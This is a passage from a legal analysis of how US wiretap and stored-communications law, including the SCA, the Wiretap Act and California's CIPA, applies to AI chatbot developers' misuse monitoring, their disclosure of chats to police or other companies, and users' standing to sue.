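A chatbot developer stores people's private writing for them, as an e-mail company does, but it is also the business they are writing to, like a shop that receives a customer's complaint. This difference affects whom the developer may show conversations to. An e-mail company would normally break the Stored Communications Act (SCA) if it gave the police a customer's messages without legal process, the customer's consent or an emergency. A shop that gave the police a customer's complaint would not break the SCA, because the customer had sent the complaint to the shop itself.

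### The two services that the Act covers

An electronic communication service gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services by means of an electronic communications system". Courts apply these definitions separately to each thing a company does, so the same company can be an electronic communication service for its messaging feature, a remote computing service for its file storage, and neither for its online shop.

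Both definitions depend on the meaning of "electronic communication". The statute, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act*, defines it as "any transfer of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence" by wire, radio or similar means, and this wording does not require the other party to be human.

The U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* sets a separate ban on disclosure for each type of service. An electronic communication service may not knowingly divulge the contents of a message "while in electronic storage by that service". The Act defines electronic storage as temporary storage on the way to delivery, or storage for backup. A log that a developer keeps for 30 days to look for abuse is arguably neither. A remote computing service may not divulge contents it holds for a customer "solely"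 to provide storage or processing, if it isn't authorized to access them to provide any other service.

Chatbots fit the definition of remote computing quite well. In 1986 Congress was thinking of hospitals and businesses that sent their records to someone else's computer for processing. A person who pastes a contract into ChatGPT and asks for a summary is doing much the same. A chatbot is harder to classify as an electronic communication service, because the user can write only to the chatbot. A feature that lets several friends talk to each other in a chat that includes the model fits that category much better.

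### Whether a prompt needs a second person

Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, argue from the law's legislative history that a prompt is the contents of an electronic communication "even if there is no second party or communicant" (quoted in Pfefferkorn). They therefore reject the objection that a communications law does not apply to chatbots because the user is not communicating with anyone.

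Pfefferkorn supports the same conclusion with precedents about websites. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data sent between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications, even though the server is a computer. Judges have disagreed about which of those data count as contents, but they have accepted that search terms and answers on an online form can. She reasons that prompts and the model's replies are therefore contents too, and that AI companies provide one or both of the services the Act covers.

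The federal government seems to agree, though the evidence is thin. A Homeland Security agent's affidavit for a warrant to OpenAI cited the SCA's rules for both kinds of service, but Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied a template written for e-mail accounts. Her view appears to be common among lawyers. Perkins Coie reports that a conference panel thought many chatbots were probably both kinds of service, although a court could use the Act's outdated definitions to decide otherwise. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* lists OpenAI with Google, Meta and Verizon as a communications provider.

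Even if a prompt is a communication, the developer does not necessarily provide a covered service. A federal court in New York treated these as separate questions in 2005, after the airline JetBlue gave passengers' data to a company working on a military project. Passengers had sent some of the data through JetBlue's website. The court held that running a website through which customers could communicate with the airline did not make it an electronic communication service, and that it was not a remote computing service either.

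The best argument against applying the Act to chatbots follows from that case. OpenAI is a party to its users' conversations, so it is not carrying their messages to someone else. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* similarly describes the Act as not applying to government access to records held by a party to the communication.

The comparison with JetBlue is imperfect because the airline's customers used its website only to book flights. ChatGPT's customers are buying the processing itself, and many also rely on the company to store their chats for later use. A chatbot with a saved history is therefore probably a remote computing service, and an electronic communication service only where it connects people with each other. That would be a problem for developers, because the Wiretap Act's ordinary-course exception protects only electronic communication services.

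The classification affects more than voluntary disclosure. *The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) examines how Congress and the courts have used the two definitions and how the definitions apply to services that use AI. Pervaiz points out that the definitions also shape Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the CLOUD Act's rules on data stored abroad, and two international conventions on cybercrime. A ruling that protected users from a developer's voluntary disclosures could therefore also help intelligence agencies argue that the developer must comply with their demands.

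### *Vita v. New England Baptist Hospital*

State courts can define a communication differently. Kathleen Vita used the websites of two Boston hospitals to look up doctors, symptoms and treatments. The sites carried tracking software from Google and Facebook, which allegedly received details of visitors' activity, including their search terms. She sued the hospitals under Massachusetts' wiretap act.

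In *Kathleen Vita vs. New England Baptist Hospital* (2024), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled for the hospitals in an opinion by Justice Scott Kafker. The state's wiretap act does not define "communication", and its legislative history concerned secret listening to conversations between people. Vita had interacted "not with another person but with a website". Because the act was ambiguous and carried criminal penalties, the court applied the rule of lenity. It added that the hospitals' alleged conduct raised serious concerns and might break other laws.

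A developer could quote that line about websites in almost any Massachusetts case about a chatbot. The user would reply that Vita was browsing information the hospitals had published to the public, whereas a chatbot writes its answer for one person, who may have just told it about a miscarriage. The court's examples of protected messages do not settle the question. They include "Internet chats with other people", which leaves out conversations with a model but would cover a chat with a bank's assistant once a human employee takes over.

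*Vita* has little direct bearing on the SCA, because the federal definition covers transfers of data "of any nature". The search terms in *Vita* were not communications under the Massachusetts act, but they could be contents under the federal cases that Pfefferkorn cites. If courts extended *Vita* to chatbots, developers could scan chats without breaking the Massachusetts act, though they would still need a defence under the federal one. But users would also lose the state act's protection against everyone else, including a stranger who secretly copied their chats. EPIC's *Massachusetts Top Court Rejects Privacy Arguments* calls the decision a blow to consumers' privacy, and a dissenting opinion criticised the hospitals' disclosures as misleading.

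### What each classification gives and costs

Under federal law, an AI developer's defence for scanning live messages and the limit on what it may disclose afterwards both depend on how its service is classified.

| If the developer is | Its defence for scanning live messages | The SCA's limit on disclosing stored chats |
|---|---|---|
| Only a party to the conversation | Party exception | None |
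| An electronic communication service, but not a party | Ordinary-course exception | No disclosure of contents in electronic storage, unless an exception applies |
| A remote computing service, but not a party | Neither exception, so it needs a party's consent | No disclosure of contents it holds solely for storage or processing, unless an exception applies |
| A party that also provides a covered service | Party exception, and the ordinary-course exception if it is an electronic communication service | The ban applies, but the developer may be able to consent to disclosure as the recipient |
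| None of these | Needs a party's consent | None |

A developer that relies on the ordinary-course exception is claiming in court to be an electronic communication service. A user whose chats it later discloses can use that claim against it. If the developer instead argues that it is only a party to the conversation, it may escape the ban, but it has no second defence if the court disagrees.

The text of the Wiretap Act suggests that a developer can be both the provider of a communication service and the recipient of messages sent through it. Section 2511(3) forbids a public communication service to divulge any message in transmission "other than one to such person or entity", meaning the provider, so Congress evidently expected providers to receive some messages themselves. For example, someone who writes from a Gmail account to Google's support desk is using Google's service and also writing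 to Google.

The SCA's exceptions cover that situation. A provider may disclose a message with the consent of the sender or of "an addressee or intended recipient", so Google could consent to disclosing a complaint it had received. If a developer is likewise the recipient of every prompt, it could consent to disclosing them all, and the ban on disclosure would hardly restrict a first-party chatbot.

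Courts may resist a result this convenient for developers. A judge could hold that the user sent the prompt to the company's computers for processing, as a hospital in 1986 might have sent its billing records, and that the company was not a correspondent. The ban would then protect users, and the developer would have trouble claiming to be a party under the Wiretap Act. Both statutes use the same definitions, so a judge who treated the developer as a recipient under only one of them would need to explain why.

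The trade-off is therefore weak for a developer that can establish that it is a party to its users' conversations, and severe for one that can't. OpenAI requires a warrant before it gives police the contents of chats, which could be used as evidence that it is a covered provider, since such a provider would be expected to require one. But OpenAI could justify the policy on Fourth Amendment grounds alone.

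In a business deployment, the developer has a weaker claim to be the recipient. A bank's customer writes to the bank, and the developer processes the text for the bank, so the developer looks like a remote computing service with the bank as its subscriber. The Act lets the subscriber of a remote computing service consent to disclosure, but it does not give the subscriber of an electronic communication service that power. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit considered a pager company that had given the city of Ontario, California, transcripts of messages a police officer sent on a pager the city paid for. The court held that the company was an electronic communication service, so the city's consent as subscriber was not enough. A bank is in a better position than the city was, because its customers are writing to it and it can consent as the recipient.

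### Whether using the data takes a company outside the Act

In a murder case, a California court found another reason why the Stored Communications Act (SCA) may not apply to a company. Adrian Pina, accused of killing his brother Samuel, wanted Samuel's social-media messages to show that his brother had been violent. Snap and Meta refused, citing the SCA. In *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024), the California Court of Appeal ruled for Pina, but sent the material to the trial judge to examine first. It held that the Act did not cover the companies because of their "ability to access and use their customers' information" for their own business.

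This reading relies on the word "solely" in the rule for remote computing. A developer that trains its models on chats, or uses them to choose advertisements, does more than store and process text for the customer. Under *Snap* it could be free to disclose those chats, while a developer that promised not to use them would remain bound by the ban. Users of a free plan that allows training might lose the Act's protection, but business customers who had turned training off might keep it.

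Misuse monitoring should not have that effect on its own. A developer that scans prompts to keep its model from helping with a bombing is still providing the processing service, unlike one that scans them to sell advertisements. But the court's phrase about the ability to access and use information is broad enough to cover nearly every company that lets its staff open flagged chats. Under that reading, the ability to use a conversation, which can make a vendor an eavesdropper under CIPA's capability test, would also release it from the federal ban on disclosure.

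Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, argue that the ruling upsets a decades-old understanding of the Act. EFF, with the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla, asked the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision. Yamada, in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications*, describes a similar brief for the Wikimedia Foundation and groups from several countries. The critics have the better argument about the Act's purpose. Most large e-mail and social-media companies use their customers' data in some way, so under the ruling the Act would protect few of the messages people send.

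### Telling the police

Suppose that the SCA covers the developer and that the developer cannot consent to disclosure as the recipient of the user's messages. A user writes that he will stab his landlord on Friday, a classifier flags the chat, and an employee reads it. The developer may give the text to the police only if one of the exceptions in § 2702(b) applies.

The emergency exception fits best. The provider must believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury "requires disclosure without delay". The danger itself does not have to be hours away. Even if the user had named a date next month, the developer could reasonably think the police needed to start looking for him now. The exception covers only communications "relating to the emergency", so the developer may send the threat and the messages that explain it, but not the user's questions about his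 divorce.

The recipient must be a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as an agency of the United States, a state or a political subdivision of a state. That includes a county sheriff in Florida but not the RCMP. On that wording, OpenAI could not have used this exception to send the RCMP the Tumbler Ridge chats, even if it had judged the danger to be an emergency. It would have had to give them to an American agency such as the FBI and rely on that agency to alert Canada. A separate exception lets providers answer orders from certain foreign governments, but it does not cover an unrequested warning. But the Act treats the user's name and account details as records, which a provider may give to anyone except a governmental entity. OpenAI could therefore have told the RCMP who the user was without disclosing the chats.

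A provider may also give a law enforcement agency contents that it "inadvertently obtained" and that appear to concern a crime. This exception does not require an emergency, so it would let a provider report a burglary confession that an engineer came across while fixing a fault in the chat history. It does not fit misuse monitoring well, because a developer that builds a classifier to find threats cannot easily say that it found one by accident. The developer has a better case if a reviewer opens a chat flagged for weapons and finds an unrelated fraud, but that case is weaker if the developer also monitors for fraud.

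Federal law requires the developer to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the developer may send contents with that report. This exception does not cover other crimes the user may have discussed.

The exception for protecting the provider's "rights or property" closely resembles the one in the Wiretap Act, so it lets a developer report someone who paid with stolen cards but does not cover a user's threat against a landlord. The disclosure must also be "necessarily incident" to protecting the provider, and closing the account often protects the provider well enough without a report to the police.

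A user's valid consent to referrals would cover all of these cases. Companies rely on their terms for that consent, but whether accepting the terms amounts to consent is disputed. Without consent, a developer has little basis under the SCA to report planned burglaries, drug sales or frauds against other people, because it searched for them and nobody's life is in danger.

The Act provides some oversight of emergency disclosures. According to the text reproduced by FindLaw, the attorney general must tell two committees of Congress each year how many accounts' contents the Department of Justice has received in this way. The report must also summarise the basis for disclosures where the department closed the investigation without charges. The figures do not include conversations that a developer sends directly to a county sheriff.

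### Warning another developer

A developer that bans someone for repeatedly asking how to make a nerve agent has a good reason to warn its competitors, but most of the exceptions do not permit this because a competitor is not a governmental entity, a law enforcement agency or the national center for child-abuse reports.

The exception for rights and property protects "the provider of that service", meaning the company that makes the disclosure. A user who moves to a competitor no longer threatens the first developer's property. The developer would have a better argument for sharing messages with the competitor if one group were attacking both companies and they needed to compare messages to stop it. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 also permits companies to share technical signs of an attack on a computer, but this does not cover chemistry questions, and the permission expires together with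 the authority to monitor unless Congress renews it.

Consent is again the broadest possible ground for disclosure. OpenAI's privacy policy and Meta's, which Cheon and colleagues quote, both list "industry peers" among the recipients of users' information. OpenAI's clause is partly circular, because it permits sharing "in compliance with the law", but under the SCA the sharing is lawful only if the user has consented.

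The developer may disclose records much more freely than contents. Under § 2702(c)(6), also in FindLaw, it may give records "to any person other than a governmental entity". It could therefore send a competitor a banned user's name, email address and IP addresses. Disclosing the reason for the ban is riskier, because contents include any information about the substance or meaning of a message. "We banned this account" is a record, but adding "for asking about nerve agents" describes what the user wrote. Disclosing a classifier score for chemical weapons carries the same risk.

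This is nearly the opposite of what developers need for safety purposes. The competitor could improve its own classifier using the text of the prompts without the user's name, with little loss of privacy for the user. But the Act most readily permits the developer to share the name without an explanation. The competitor cannot tell from a name whether the ban was a mistake, so a novelist whom one company misjudged could lose access to several services. In Europe, sharing either the name or an identifiable conversation would require a legal basis under the GDPR.

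Congress allows the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children to give online services digital fingerprints of reported child-abuse images, so each service can look for the same file without learning who uploaded it. This method works less well for text, because an attacker can rephrase a prompt in seconds.

### What companies tell users about referrals

Because the SCA permits emergency referrals and does not require them, users can learn when a company will make one only from its own documents. Cheon and colleagues tested how much six companies disclose. They looked at three settings in which people may pass on private information, namely counselling, online posts and private messages, and drew up eight criteria:

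- The harm is serious.
- The harm is imminent.
- The target is identifiable.
- A person judges the case, on facts of a kind that the company has disclosed in advance.
- The report goes to a suitable recipient.
- The company sends only the information that is needed.
- The state separately controls any use of the conversation to punish the user.
- The company gives notice in advance and, ideally, tells the user afterwards.

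They treated some criteria as essential and allowed exceptions to others. For example, a referral without serious harm could never be justified, but one without an imminent date could be if the user had obtained a weapon and a person had confirmed the intent to attack. They did not apply the criterion on punishment to the companies because it concerns the state.

Three of the researchers then independently judged each company on eight points, counting the two kinds of notice separately. They initially agreed on 40 of the 48 judgments, and on 41 after they settled a rule about which documents take priority and reviewed seven judgments. The majority decided the rest.

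No company required an identifiable target before referring a user to the police, and none promised to tell the user afterwards, although five have a policy of telling users about government requests. Only OpenAI said that people decide whether to make a referral and that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. Only Microsoft said it limits how much information it sends. Anthropic's policy allows it to share information to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property", and its terms reserve the right to report users at its sole discretion. If the SCA covers Anthropic, those clauses allow more disclosure than the Act's emergency exception, which does not mention property. Anthropic would need the user's consent or another exception for disclosures that the emergency exception does not cover.

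The finding that OpenAI limits referrals to threats of violence depends on the rule about priority. All three researchers at first took OpenAI's broad privacy policy as the scope of its referrals, and on that reading none of the six companies limited referrals to threats to life or safety. The researchers acknowledge that their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they wrote the guidelines they applied. Some of the documents from Google, Microsoft and Meta were company-wide policies not written for chatbots. The study covers only published documents, so it cannot show how often companies make bad referrals.

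Cheon and colleagues also propose requiring a judge's approval before prosecutors could punish a user for a referred conversation itself, a safeguard the SCA lacks. American law already has a similar rule for records of addiction treatment. The police could still act on a threat immediately, but someone who had only vented to a chatbot would have some protection from a criminal charge based on those words.

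### What would settle the classification

The SCA lets people sue over unlawful disclosures, but a lawsuit over a police referral may not settle whether the law covers an AI developer, because a judge who found a real emergency could dismiss the case without deciding that. Lawsuits against companies that clearly carry messages, as Yahoo does with its e-mail service, can also leave that question open. In *Rosenow v. Facebook, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, Carsten Rosenow, whom Yahoo and Facebook had reported for child exploitation, sued both companies under the SCA for investigating his accounts and disclosing his communications to federal agencies.

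A non-emergency disclosure would be a better test, such as one developer sending another the full chats of a banned user. The court would have to ask whether the sender was a covered service and, if so, whether it could consent as the recipient of the prompts. The question could also arise if a defendant, like Pina, subpoenaed a dead man's ChatGPT history. OpenAI could refuse by arguing that the SCA covered it, but would then find it hard to deny that it was covered in a later case about its own disclosures. The California Supreme Court could narrow the problem by rejecting the appeal court's reasoning in *Snap*, but its reading of a federal statute would not bind federal courts.

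Congress could settle the matter more clearly. Pell and Salgado propose to redefine "processing services" to suit modern technology, and to require a warrant whenever the government compels a provider to hand over content. Their definition could bring chatbots within the Act, but to restrict voluntary disclosure, Congress would also have to decide whether a company is the recipient of a prompt that its own model answers. If Congress decided that it is not, developers would lose their best defence under the Wiretap Act, so Congress would need to expressly permit them to scan for misuse.

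## Whether a machine scan counts as listening

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about her miscarriage. A classifier scores the message 0.02 for violence, the developer discards the score, and nobody reads the message. The GDPR covers this scan, but it is much less clear that the scan counts as listening under American law.

Whether a machine scan counts as listening depends on three legal tests that are easy to confuse. Two come from the eavesdropping statutes and concern whether the developer acquired or read the "contents" of the message, and whether it did so while the message was "in transit". The third, standing, is whether the user suffered the kind of injury that lets a federal court hear the case. A scan can violate a statute without causing such an injury, and vice versa.

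### Contents, and what it means to read them

The Ninth Circuit gives "contents" the same broad meaning in CIPA as in the federal Wiretap Act. A typed chat message plainly qualifies, so court disputes have mostly been about less obvious material, such as clicks and web addresses.

Erica Mikulsky sued the department store Bloomingdale's over software that recorded visitors' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on its website. According to National Law Review, she alleged that the software company could search every recorded visit and create "fingerprints" to follow people from site to site. The trial judge thought none of this was the contents of a communication. According to the law firm Proskauer, Bloomingdale's argued on appeal that it had masked the text fields, so the software company could not see what visitors typed. In *Mikulsky v. Bloomingdale's, LLC* (2025), three Ninth Circuit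 judges revived the CIPA claim because Mikulsky had alleged that the software captured what she communicated in real time, and not merely the "characteristics" of the communication. Their three-page order does not explain how to distinguish the two.

In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California explained more fully when a web address counts as the contents of a communication. The clinic's website sent Meta the address of each page a visitor opened. Chhabria treated the addresses as contents because they revealed that Jane Doe had researched anorexia and looked at treatment centres. Addresses that gave only basic identifying information would not have counted.

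Acquiring contents is enough under the federal Act, but the clause of CIPA that plaintiffs use most applies only to someone who reads them, or tries to read or learn them. Meta had used software to filter the addresses and remove details it did not want to store, and Doe called this reading. Chhabria disagreed, writing that reading requires "some effort at understanding the substantive meaning" of a message. He considered the filter more like sorting mail.

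A developer could say the same about a list of forbidden words. But a misuse classifier usually has to work out what the user means. A model that decides whether a "bomb" is a weapon or a stage prop does much what a person would do with the same sentence, so most misuse classifiers probably do read under Chhabria's definition. The developer could still argue that only people can read. On that view, a company could have software summarize every phone call in California and act on the summaries without reading anything, which is hard to reconcile with a statute aimed at new eavesdropping devices.

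### When a message is in transit

Mikulsky's victory came on a motion to dismiss, but plaintiffs have done worse once they needed evidence. On the same day in June 2025, the same three judges heard the appeal of Nora Gutierrez, who had used the customer-service chat on the website of the shoe company Converse. Salesforce supplied the chat software and stored the messages. Mayer Brown's *CIPA Claims Stumble at Summary Judgment* (2025) explains that the messages travelled encrypted and in separate packets and that, according to Converse's expert, Salesforce might have access to the chats only if Converse asked for technical help.

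In *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Converse because Gutierrez's evidence showed, at best, that Salesforce "could read" the messages. She relied on the encryption that Salesforce added to each message and on a spreadsheet that allegedly showed logins from Salesforce accounts. Her claim would also have failed under the capability test, which determines only whether a vendor is an outsider. An outsider still has to read a message, or try to, before it violates this clause.

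Judge Jay Bybee wrote separately about CIPA's first clause, which forbids tapping a telephone wire. He would not apply it to internet messages, because legislators could not have imagined them in 1967 and did not change the clause when they later added rules for cordless and mobile phones. He thought plaintiffs should use California's 2018 consumer privacy law, and suspected that they preferred CIPA because it pays $5,000 per violation instead of $750. But the 2018 law would rarely help a chatbot user. By Bybee's own description, the lawsuits it allows concern data leaked through a business's poor security, whereas a bank sends its chats to a developer on purpose. His argument also does not affect CIPA's ban on reading messages, which most claims about typed chats rely on.

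A trial judge had already interpreted transit narrowly in April 2025, in *Torres v. Prudential*. According to Mayer Brown, a vendor's software logged keystrokes and clicks while people filled in a form for a life-insurance quote, then rebuilt each visit as a replay. Some of the vendor's employees could watch the replays to fix faults. The judge found no violation because the data became readable only after the software had stored and reassembled them.

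Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court reached a similar result in a case reported in February 2026, about a chat box on the website of the retailer Beyond Yoga. Inside Class Actions, a blog by lawyers who defend companies in such cases, reports that the retailer's expert showed that the messages were encrypted all the way, so the vendor could not have intercepted their content in transit. The plaintiff's expert had not signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, so Kuhl could not use it. The passages the plaintiff cited also concerned the vendor's own website, not the retailer's.

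An AI developer cannot fully use this defence, because its servers must decrypt a message before the model can answer it, and the classifier processes the same readable text. The developer would have to argue that the message had already arrived when the classifier processed it. *Doe* supports that argument, because Chhabria held that transit ends when a message reaches its intended recipient. Meta received its copy about 0.2 seconds after the clinic's website received the original, which was too late to count as an interception. Chhabria admitted that this outcome was strange and that courts, "including probably this one", had been inconsistent. Some judges require only that the vendor capture the message at about the same moment.

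Doe also argued that a company attempts "to learn" a message's contents in transit when it captures the message live to study later. Chhabria found this plausible but rejected it because section 632, CIPA's separate ban on recording confidential conversations, seemed to cover such conduct already. He resolved the remaining doubt in the defendant's favor under the rule of lenity. He reached his conclusion on transit "without a great deal of confidence", so an appeals court could well disagree.

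### What a federal court accepts as an injury

Under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, a plaintiff does not have standing merely because the defendant broke a statute. The plaintiff must also have suffered a concrete harm that closely resembles one American courts have traditionally recognised. The secret listening alleged in *Lisota* was such a harm.

Ashley Popa sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law after browsing a pet-supplies website that used Microsoft software to record and replay visits. In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Judge Jed Rakoff, sitting temporarily with the Ninth Circuit, compared the software to a shop clerk who watches customers to see which aisles are popular. The software had collected, at most, her taste in pet products and the name of her street. Rakoff wrote that the common law had never contained a "free-roaming privacy right",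 only specific wrongs, but he left room for claims about sensitive medical or financial information.

Popa's lawyers argued that legislatures may forbid eavesdropping "regardless of the topic of the conversation", according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms*. Wiretap laws do apply regardless of topic, but after *TransUnion* the wording of a statute cannot create an injury by itself. Dempsey, in *Ninth Circuit takes cautious approach to privacy and data security standing*, considers the court slightly stricter than some other federal appeals courts. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit*, expects few similar cases to survive in the Ninth Circuit because plaintiffs seldom have evidence of a further harm when they file.

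Later rulings depend heavily on what the plaintiff revealed. In *Doe*, Chhabria found standing because the web addresses suggested she was seeking treatment for an eating disorder, which he contrasted with shopping for a football jersey. *Recording of Customer Service Call “Not Private or Personal Enough”* (Dissent, 2025) describes his earlier dismissal of a case about recorded calls to clothing retailers. A medical subject is not always enough. *Sensitive Search Terms Not Enough to Establish Article III Standing Under Popa* (Inside Class Actions, 2026) describes a suit by a man who had researched sensitive topics on a health website. A judge in San Diego held that he had no standing because nothing in his search terms connected them to his own medical history.

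Chatbot users are often in a better position than he was, because they tend to explain why they are asking. A search for "miscarriage symptoms" could come from a student, but a user who tells a chatbot that she miscarried last week has disclosed her own medical history. Courts will probably see a meaningful difference between recording website visits and transcribing calls when the caller has given a card number or described an illness. If they saw none, Aiello's objection to the capability test would prevail.

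The plaintiffs' problem in *Thele v. Google* was instead that they could not identify any data of their own that Gemini had accessed. They said only that Google had switched Gemini on by default and that Gemini "could have" gleaned financial, medical or employment details from their messages. According to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), Judge Noel Wise observed that they had not noticed targeted advertisements, personalised suggestions or any other change in their services. Wen, a defence lawyer, explains that Wise also held that they could not seek an order against future scanning, because they could remove the risk by switching the feature off.

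Neither part of this reasoning applies easily to misuse monitoring. Users cannot switch off a developer's safety classifiers. OpenAI's published statement that its classifiers assess text in real time also gives a ChatGPT user much of the basis the *Thele* plaintiffs lacked for believing that software processed her own messages. She would still have to show that those messages were private enough.

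An older decision is more favourable to users. In *Campbell v. St. John* (2020), an appeal in the Facebook case about private messages, the Ninth Circuit found a concrete injury because Facebook had allegedly intercepted, catalogued and used the links that people sent each other. The court reasoned that wiretap laws protect a substantive right to privacy, according to EPIC's *Appeals Court Affirms Consumer Rights to Facebook Suit, But Upholds Ineffective Settlement* (2020). *Campbell* came before *TransUnion*, and Rakoff criticised the same reasoning in another early case without overruling it.

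Otter.ai, which makes an AI notetaker, also argued in 2026 that the people suing it had suffered no concrete injury, but the main claims went ahead. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own models. But Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that several plaintiffs had failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy.

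### Four points in a monitoring system

A classifier that runs before the answer is the most exposed to the eavesdropping statutes. The exposure is lower on a first-party service, because the message has already reached its intended recipient, the developer, which can also claim to be a party to the conversation. In a business deployment, such as a bank's, the exposure depends on the message's route. If the bank's server receives a customer's question and forwards it, the developer gets it after the bank does, much as Meta got its copy after the clinic. If the chat window sends the question straight to the developer, the classifier may read it first. A plaintiff can also point out that CIPA covers messages while they are being "received at any place within this state", which might include the moment of arrival. Scanning live voice calls is harder to defend, because software may analyze the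 first half of a sentence while the caller is still speaking.

Running the classifier on stored logs avoids most of the argument about whether messages were read in transit. The developer still faces risk under section 632, because making the log may count as recording a confidential conversation even if no classifier examines it. A user who sued in federal court would still need to show an injury, and the Otter ruling suggests that the developer's use of the stored text could qualify.

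When a reviewer opens a flagged conversation, a person has clearly read it. But the reviewer reads it from storage, perhaps hours later, so the rules on interception apply least to the step that many users would mind most. The user's argument for standing is strongest here, because a stranger who reads about her miscarriage is much closer to a traditional intruder than the shop clerk in Popa was. Her difficulty is proving that someone read the conversation. Gutierrez had only a disputed spreadsheet of logins, whereas a company that records every access, as Anthropic does under its June 2026 terms, would hold the evidence that Gutierrez lacked.

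*TransUnion* is very similar to the case of a score kept after the text is deleted, such as a 0.94 for violence left over from a novelist's murder scene. The credit agency had marked some people's files as a "potential match" for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Only those whose reports it had sent to other businesses could sue. For the rest, the misleading entry stayed in an internal file and caused no concrete harm. In *Phillips v. U.S. Customs & Border Protection* (2023), which Rakoff discusses, the Ninth Circuit added that keeping illegally obtained records is not an injury in itself, though a material risk of future harm could be.

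The novelist therefore probably could not sue in federal court while the score stayed in the developer's files. She would have a much better case if the developer sent it to the police or another company. Commercial profiling may also be enough for standing. Law360's *Smart TV Viewer Data Class Action Narrowed, But Privacy Claims Proceed* (2026) reports that a judge found standing where a data company had allegedly profiled television viewers and made money from their identifiable viewing histories.

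### Whether a scan that nobody sees does any harm

Developers can argue that a loss of privacy requires a person to learn something, and nobody learned about the miscarriage in the first example. The classifier's scan did not expose the user to judgment, gossip or recognition in public. Spam filters have processed private e-mail for decades on the same basis. If the law treated every scan as an injury, a developer could owe damages to millions of people whose lives had not changed.

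Privacy advocates can reply that every later step depends on the scan. A company's staff could never read 100 million conversations to find the few that worry them, but software lets the company monitor every user and select those few. Users do not know in advance which messages the software will select, so some will censor themselves. The company can also switch the scan's target overnight, from bomb-making to abortion pills, without users noticing. If legal limits apply only when a person reads a message, the company will already have built the means to find any message it wants.

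The developers' argument is persuasive for a classifier that blocks an answer and then discards the text and the score. It is much weaker where a score can lead the developer to store the conversation, have a person read it or report it to the police, because the scan is then the first step in a process that can plainly hurt the user. The advocates' argument justifies limits on those later steps, but it does not show that each harmless scan is an injury worth $5,000. Their best point is about self-censorship. A promise to discard scores would reduce self-censorship only among users who believed the promise, and users cannot check whether it is kept.

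### Why a dismissal may not end the case

The rule on standing comes from Article III of the US Constitution and binds only federal courts. A federal judge who finds no injury cannot decide whether the defendant broke the law. In another suit against Converse, over tracking software, the judge dismissed the case without ruling on whether the software was illegal, according to National Law Review. Likewise, *Popa* does not establish that recording website visits is lawful, nor does the *Thele* ruling establish that Gemini may scan people's e-mail.

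Many CIPA cases start in state court. In *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc* (C.D. Cal. 2024), for example, the plaintiff first filed in state court in Los Angeles. A defendant can often move such a case to federal court, but a federal judge who finds no standing will usually send it back. A plaintiff who began in federal court can generally refile in state court if the deadline has not passed. Because CIPA does not require proof of a loss, a developer that wins on standing may still face a large claim in a less convenient court.

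State courts do not always favour plaintiffs. Beyond Yoga won in one, and its victory is more significant than Microsoft's in *Popa* because Judge Kuhl ruled that the plaintiff had no evidence of a violation.

### What would settle the question

Much of the uncertainty is about facts that only developers know, such as where a message was when the classifier received it, whether a copy remained afterwards and whether anyone opened it. Plaintiffs can usually demand records of these facts only after surviving a motion to dismiss. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reports that the *Thele* plaintiffs' amended complaint, filed by mid-August, accuses Google of secretly enabling Gemini to scan their e-mails, messages and video chats. If they can identify which of their messages Gemini processed, the judge may have to decide whether an automated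 scan with no visible result is an injury.

Similar claims are pending against ChatGPT and Grok, and Dinzeo (2026) writes in *AI changes the conversation around California’s wiretap law* that the Otter ruling offers clues about those cases but also complicates them. A higher court still needs to settle the law, because *Gutierrez* and *Mikulsky* are unpublished decisions, which do not bind other judges, and trial courts continue to disagree. Daily Journal's *Recent rulings narrow reach of CIPA, but broader privacy fight continues* (2026) reports that one federal magistrate judge held in 2026 that CIPA's consent rule did not cover the internet-based phone system that Papa John's used. If other judges agreed, many AI voice agents might fall outside that rule. Ari Waldman, a law professor quoted in the same article, expects appeals courts to clarify the law somewhat in 2027.

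A California appellate opinion on what "reads" and "in transit" mean for software would settle the most under CIPA, but the Ninth Circuit would have to settle standing for the federal courts it covers. The ideal test case would involve an intimate message that a classifier scored and nobody read, with no later use of the text or the score. Few plaintiffs will bring such a case, because they are more likely to win if they also allege that the company used their words for model training or advertising. A judge can then rule on those allegations without deciding whether the scan alone was enough.

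## Whether users have agreed to be monitored

Valid consent from users would settle most disputes under American wiretap law in a developer's favour. The developer would not need to prove that it was a party to the conversation, or that an automated scan does not count as listening. Most developers seek consent through terms of service and a privacy policy, which users accept when they sign up but rarely read.

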